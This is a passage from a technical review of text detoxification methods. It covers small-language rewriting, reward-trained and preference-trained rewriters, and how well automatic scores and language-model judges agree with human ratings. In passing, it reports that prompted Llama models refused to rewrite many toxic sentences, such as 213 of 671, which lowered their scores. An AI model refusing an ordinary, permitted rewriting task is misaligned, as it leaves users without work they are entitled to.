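Some languages have neither a large set of pairs nor a good model. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (Agbeyangi, 2026) describes a system that uses 178 hand-made pairs in each language and runs on an ordinary laptop. A logistic regression classifier decides whether a sentence is toxic. If it is, the program looks for the same sentence among the pairs and returns the stored rewrite. If it finds no match, it replaces words that appear in a small dictionary of offensive terms.

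The classifier was right 63% of the time in isiXhosa and 83% in Yorùbá. Agbeyangi reports that the rewriting step detoxified every toxic sentence the classifier detected, but a stored rewrite will always succeed on a sentence already in the collection. Agbeyangi reports no J score and no comparison with a trained rewriter.

Some of the pairs also change the message. One Yorùbá sentence tells somebody there is no hope for them, and its rewrite says there is hope if they work hard. This is kinder but reverses the claim, as some of CAE-T5's rewrites did.

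### Rewarding better rewrites

All of these methods still give the model a sentence to imitate. Yu and colleagues got by with about 2,000 human pairs because they then rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for the better of its own rewrites. Each of its four rewrites o of a toxic sentence s earned the reward

R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is clean, Sim is its similarity to the original, and λ was 5. The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group:

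A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rewrites with a positive A become more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Here is a group of four with invented scores:

| Rewrite of "this stupid rule helps nobody" | NonToxic | Sim | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this stupid rule helps nobody | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −1.52 |
| this silly rule helps nobody | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3.40 | −0.27 |
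| this bad rule helps nobody | 0.95 | 0.85 | 5.60 | +1.00 |
| rules can be useful | 0.99 | 0.30 | 5.25 | +0.79 |

None of this requires a human rewrite. But the last sentence, which contradicts the writer, scores almost as high as the good rewrite, because the reward adds its two parts and, with λ at 5, a clean sentence scores well whatever it is about. Multiplying the two parts would have given 0.81 for the good rewrite and 0.30 for the contradiction.

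Two further terms keep the model from chasing the reward too far. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability under the model as it was after training on pairs. For each token, training tries to increase

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · (r − 1 − log r)

The clip function limits r to a narrow band around 1. If ε were 0.2, making a good token 50% more probable would raise the objective no more than making it 20% more probable. The last term is zero when r is 1 and penalizes the model as it drifts from its starting point, so the human pairs influence the model even in the reward stage.

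### Reward training against all the pairs

The table shows J for models trained on all the *ParaDetox* pairs and for models trained first on a filtered fifth of the pairs and then with the reward. Yu and colleagues also tested the models on the two unfamiliar datasets where the released *ParaDetox* model had left a lot of toxicity.

| Training | *ParaDetox* | Hugging Face data | *DetoxLLM* data |
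|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all pairs | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fifth of the pairs, then reward | **0.696** | **0.727** | 0.513 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | 0.669 | 0.656 | 0.406 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a fifth of the pairs, then reward | 0.683 | 0.714 | **0.519** |

On *ParaDetox*, replacing most of the pairs with a reward raised J by 0.042 for Llama and 0.014 for Qwen, but these gains are uncertain. Yu and colleagues also discarded pairs below a similarity threshold. When they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4, which added only 83 pairs, Llama's J fell from 0.696 to 0.645. Adding so few pairs shouldn't change J that much, so it probably varies by several hundredths from run to run. With the other settings they tried, Llama scored between 0.645 and 0.685, close to the 0.654 it reached with all the pairs.

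The gains are larger on unfamiliar text: 0.040 and 0.058 on the Hugging Face data, and 0.068 and 0.113 on the *DetoxLLM* data. The reward may carry over better because it applies to whatever the model writes, while a model that imitates 11,000 crowd rewrites learns the changes those workers made to those comments.

When prompted with five example pairs and given no training, Qwen scored 0.639 on *ParaDetox*, only 0.030 below its score after training on all the pairs. Llama scored 0.375 with the same prompting, largely because it refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences.

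Refusals also lowered the score of the Llama model trained with the reward alone. When it did answer, about 92% of its rewrites passed as non-toxic, compared with 95% for the model also trained on unfiltered pairs. Its similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the other model. Excluding refusals, the pairs mostly helped the model keep the meaning, as they had in the human ratings of the *ParaDetox* systems.

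### Learning from a pass or a fail

*Learning from Response not Preference* trains a T5 paraphraser without any pairs, using only a toxicity classifier's yes-or-no output as the reward. The method is called Stackelberg response optimisation (SRO), after a type of game in which a leader, here the paraphraser, moves first and a follower, here the classifier, responds.

The loss adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on a preferred and a rejected answer. For a toxic sentence x and a paraphrase y, let

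h(y) = β · log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

where P₀ is the paraphraser before this training. The value of h rises as the model comes to favour y more than it used to. With σ as the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the loss is

- −log σ(h(y) − h(x)) if y passes, so that the paraphrase gains on the toxic original;
- −log σ(−h(y)) if y fails, so that the paraphrase becomes less probable.

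Ordinary DPO does not use the second case, but learning from failures helped. J fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the researchers discarded failed paraphrases, and to 0.20 when they left out the comparison between successful paraphrases and the original.

Neither case measures whether the rewrite preserves meaning. SRO relies on the paraphraser's existing ability to do so, and its high similarity score suggests that this ability was enough for the *ParaDetox* sentences.

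SRO's J of 0.66 matches the score Yu and colleagues got from BART and is far above the 0.47 they got from T5, with both models trained on all the pairs. SRO is a T5 too, but it started from a version that could already paraphrase, while theirs had to learn rewriting from the pairs and sometimes output refusals. The two papers also calculate J differently. SRO's J is the product of its average scores, which can differ by a few hundredths from a per-sentence average.

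### Where the reward comes from

The classifier used to train SRO was a simple support vector machine working on word frequencies, but it was right on 98.6% of held-out comments. Making it pass a tenth of the paraphrases unchecked cut J sharply. Making it fail a tenth unchecked lowered J further, to 0.30, and making it fail half unchecked lowered J to 0.20.

Relying on a toxicity classifier for the reward could be a serious obstacle outside English. The classifier in the nine-language experiments rejected most of the human rewrites in Chinese and Hindi, so a reward based on it would penalize most good rewrites in those languages. A developer without pairs in such a language would first need a better classifier, which would require more labelled text.

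Yu and colleagues and the SRO paper tested only English. The best evidence from another language is MarSanAI's Russian entry at PAN 2024, which clearly beat Delete in the human ratings. But Russian has plenty of labelled comments to train a classifier on, and the team may also have used the Russian pairs.

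## How well the scores track human judgment

Automatic scores usually rank a good rewriter above a poor one, but they are much worse at measuring how large the gap is. On the English *ParaDetox* test set, BART led ParaGeDi by 0.06 on J and by 0.39 in human ratings. The newer scores from PAN 2025 agree better with human judgment, but they all compare the output with a human rewrite, which can favour models trained on such rewrites.

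### Fifteen sets of Russian rewrites

Logacheva and colleagues compared J with the human joint score for everything rated in the Russian competition, including the baselines and the human rewrites. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.35.

Most of the disagreement between J and human judgment comes from the adversarial entry and the human rewrites, which J ranked least accurately. Without those two, the published scores give a correlation of 0.82. Both J and people ranked all the remaining systems trained on pairs above masked replacement and Delete, but J did not accurately reflect the size of the gap.

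The separate scores tracked human judgment poorly. Across the 15 sets, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.03 with human ratings of whether the meaning was kept. Its correlation with human ratings of non-toxicity was −0.78, so systems that scored well on similarity tended to leave the insults in. The human rewrites had the lowest similarity, at 0.72, yet people judged that 82% of them kept the meaning. For RoBERTa-replace, similarity was 0.89 and people judged that 62% of the rewrites kept the meaning.

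For individual sentences, the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.42 for toxicity, 0.25 for meaning, 0.14 for J and practically zero for fluency. The toxicity classifier's scores matched human judgments much better on the outputs of Delete and RoBERTa-replace than on those of other systems. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that automatic scores become less reliable as the systems get better. If so, the scores are less reliable for the systems trained on parallel data, which were the better ones here.

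Human raters also disagree with each other. The crowd workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.52 for toxicity, 0.45 for meaning and 0.39 for fluency. Experts agreed only slightly more. With three answers per question, about 10% of the combined labels were wrong. With ten, the error rate was at most 3% for toxicity and meaning and 6% for fluency. Random errors like these mostly make a difference between two systems harder to detect, so they are unlikely to cause a large gap.

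### The nine-language benchmark

Protasov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in nine languages. They checked how well each automatic score correlated with the human rating of the same property, using the PAN 2024 ratings of 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems.

| Property | Scores compared | Best agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | ChrF and several COMET models, which come from translation research | XCOMET-XXL and its compressed version, XCOMET-lite, in most languages |
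| Meaning | Similarity to the input, to the human rewrite, or to both; also ChrF and COMET | Similarity to the input in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi |
| Non-toxicity | A classifier applied to the output alone; the PAN 2025 rule, which also uses the input and the human rewrite | The PAN 2025 rule, except in English |
| All three | The PAN 2024 formula; the PAN 2025 formula; XCOMET-lite times the toxicity rule | The PAN 2025 formula in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian; the shorter product in the other four |

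The PAN 2024 formula tracked human judgment least well in every language. It used ChrF for fluency, and in seven of the nine languages ChrF had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency. *SynthDetoxM* and the nine-language experiments with 400 pairs per language also used this kind of formula, so the small gaps they report are less reliable than the decimal places make them look.

For fluency, Protasov and colleagues recommend XCOMET-lite, which did about as well as the much larger XCOMET-XXL. The shorter product of scores leaves out similarity because XCOMET already compares the output with both the input and the human rewrite.

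Their advice on measuring meaning is harder to reconcile with the results. They prefer COMET models to embedding similarity, although plain similarity to the toxic input agreed best with human ratings in five languages. They suggest that raters may favour text that stays close to the original. That could well be true, but if so, the ratings are partly at fault and can't be used to validate a metric.

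*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) tested content-preservation metrics on outputs from five sources, human-written text from three, and a new test set built to be difficult. Similarity metrics appeared to work well on the ordinary data. Only the new set showed that they were unsuitable, because they don't distinguish changes in content from changes in style. According to the paper, the high correlations in earlier work came from the nature of the test data.

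Most of the 20 systems rated at PAN 2024 used parallel pairs or example rewrites, and only one team used masked-word replacement. A metric can therefore correlate well with human ratings on that collection and still give badly wrong scores to CondBERT, which also works by replacing masked words.

### Training a language model to judge

For PAN 2025, Dementieva and colleagues tested language models as judges. They gave six general models an instruction and a few examples. They also trained two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 12,279 human-rated pairs of a toxic sentence and its rewrite, and kept another 4,320 pairs for testing. The trained Llama's scores agreed best with human ratings in most languages on both toxicity and meaning, so the organisers chose it as their judge.

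No general model reached a correlation of 0.35 with human fluency ratings in any language. Training didn't help, because 11,295 of the training rewrites were rated as fluent as the original and 984 were not. The models learned to label every rewrite fluent, which would have been correct 92% of the time. The organisers therefore kept XCOMET for fluency, even in the judge's joint score. Protasov and colleagues did report results for a Llama trained on fluency ratings, which had the highest correlation in English but did poorly in most other languages.

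The test was probably rather easy for the trained judge, because much or all of the training data came from the same competition as the test pairs. The organisers say they also trained on the 2022 Russian ratings, but the two sets add up to 16,599 pairs, almost exactly the size of the PAN 2024 collection alone.

Among judges used without training, the best one depended on the property being scored. In the nine-language benchmark, at least one general model beat the PAN 2025 toxicity rule in every language except Chinese, while the weighted similarity score beat the general models on meaning in six languages. But on the 2022 Russian ratings, the toxicity rule beat both of the language models that Protasov and colleagues tried. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee (2025) found that newer metrics and language-model judges are more informative than the usual style-transfer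 scores.

People rated both SmurfCat's mT0 and Delete in 2024, which allows a more direct check of the comparison that matters here. The table shows mT0's lead over Delete.

| Language | People, 2024 | Judge, 2025 | J, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Russian | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Ukrainian | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
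| Arabic | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| German | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Amharic | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **0.18** | **0.21** | **0.14** |

Averaged across languages, the gaps measured by the judge and by J are fairly close to the gap in human ratings. In a single language, the judge's gap is typically off by about 0.07 and J's by about 0.08. In Hindi, both show a clear lead where people saw a near tie. Some of this error is noise in the human ratings, which cover only 100 sentences per language. The 2025 outputs and samples may also differ a little from those that people rated. Neither score is accurate enough to rank the languages by the size of their gap.

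### A reversed complaint with a good score

Suppose someone writes "the mayor did a crappy job on the bridge," and the human rewrite changes "crappy" to "bad." In the table below, the STA and SIM values are invented, but overlap is calculated as twice the number of words that the output shares with the human rewrite, divided by their combined word count.

| Output | STA | SIM | Overlap | Product | Meaning kept? |
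|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mayor did a bad job on the bridge | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.88 | yes |
| the mayor did a job on the bridge | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.84 | no |
| the mayor did a great job on the bridge | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | **0.79** | no |
| the mayor handled the bridge poorly | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.53 | **0.41** | yes |

An output that turns the complaint into praise scores almost twice as high as an accurate paraphrase. Swapping "bad" for "great" changes only one word, so the output stays close to both the input and the human rewrite, and "great" is, if anything, less toxic than "bad." A person asked whether the two sentences mean the same thing would give it 0.

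Replacing the overlap score with a fluency classifier doesn't solve this. If the classifier gave every output 0.95, the praise would score 0.85 and the paraphrase 0.73. The PAN 2025 toxicity rule doesn't solve it either, because "Great" is less toxic than the human rewrite and so gets the full toxicity score.

Masked-word replacement is especially prone to this kind of error, as CondBERT's rewrites showed, so scores that miss it overrate such systems relative to models trained on parallel data.

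### Which way each score leans

Scoring rewrites by their overlap with a human rewrite mostly helps models trained on pairs. The advantage is greatest when the same annotators wrote the training and test rewrites, because the model learns their habits along with the task. A prompted model may lose points for wording that is different but just as good. In English at PAN 2025, o3-mini, which had no example pairs, scored lower than mT0 on J (0.688 against 0.727) but higher with the judge (0.893 against 0.843). Its similarity score, which gives the human rewrite a weight of 0.6, was 0.768, while its meaning score from the judge was 0.995.

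Scoring by overlap also helps systems that barely change the text. On the Russian test set, the unchanged input had a ChrF score of 0.56, and the ruT5 baseline had 0.57. Where annotators often deleted words, as in Spanish, a system that deletes words on a fixed list can match their rewrites without any training.

The PAN 2025 formula also makes the human rewrites very hard to beat, because it compares them with themselves. They got an STA of 1.00 in all 15 languages. This is largely why Dementieva and colleagues found that no team outperformed the human rewrites on this score. Several systems did outperform the human rewrites on the judge's score.

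Embedding similarity favours small edits, so it overrates deletion and word replacement and makes the gap look smaller. In English at PAN 2025, Delete scored slightly higher than mT0 on similarity (0.882 against 0.872), but the judge scored it much lower for meaning (0.768 against 0.965). Delete's lead on similarity isn't always unfair to mT0, because in German, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian the judge also found that Delete kept the meaning more often.

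Toxicity classifiers favor systems that remove more than they need to. A vague or cheerful sentence scores at least as well as one that keeps the criticism, which raises the scores of steered paraphrasers and masked replacement. On *ParaDetox*, ParaGeDi and CondBERT both had a higher STA than the human rewrites. Models trained on pairs make lighter edits and score lower for any rudeness that remains, so this bias narrows the measured gap between systems trained with and without parallel data.

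Together with similarity, it probably explains much of the difference between 0.06 and 0.39 in English. CondBERT scored higher because of both biases, and J had no component that could detect a reversed opinion.

Selecting outputs with the scoring models raises the automatic scores of any system that does it. ruT5-large did this in the Russian competition and beat the ruT5 baseline on J, but not in human ratings. So far, the systems that have done this most openly, including SmurfCat and Tatoxa, were trained on human, translated or synthetic pairs, so their leads over unsupervised systems on automatic scores are probably inflated. An unsupervised system trained with a toxicity classifier as its reward can also get inflated scores if the scoring classifier makes mistakes similar to those of the reward classifier.

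### Which gaps to trust

The most reliable gaps come from people who rated both systems on the same toxic sentences and compared each output with the original instead of a reference rewrite. BART's lead of 0.39 over ParaGeDi was measured this way. With 200 sentences, chance could shift that lead by about 0.09 either way, so it would still be large. The Russian lead of 0.44 over masked replacement and SmurfCat's average lead of 0.18 over Delete were also measured this way. The PAN 2024 figures for single languages are less certain.

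The judge's average gap for the nine older languages is close to the gap in human ratings, so a large average difference in its scores is probably real. Nobody has checked the judge against human ratings for the six newer languages. The French result is more convincing than the Tatar one because the French lead is about 0.2 on both the judge's score and J, while the Tatar lead is 0.08 on one and 0.01 on the other.

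A difference of a few hundredths on J is too small to rely on, even within one study. A larger difference may also be misleading if a system chose its outputs using the scoring models, if ChrF was used to measure fluency, or if the toxicity classifier labels most human rewrites as toxic, as it did in Chinese and Hindi.
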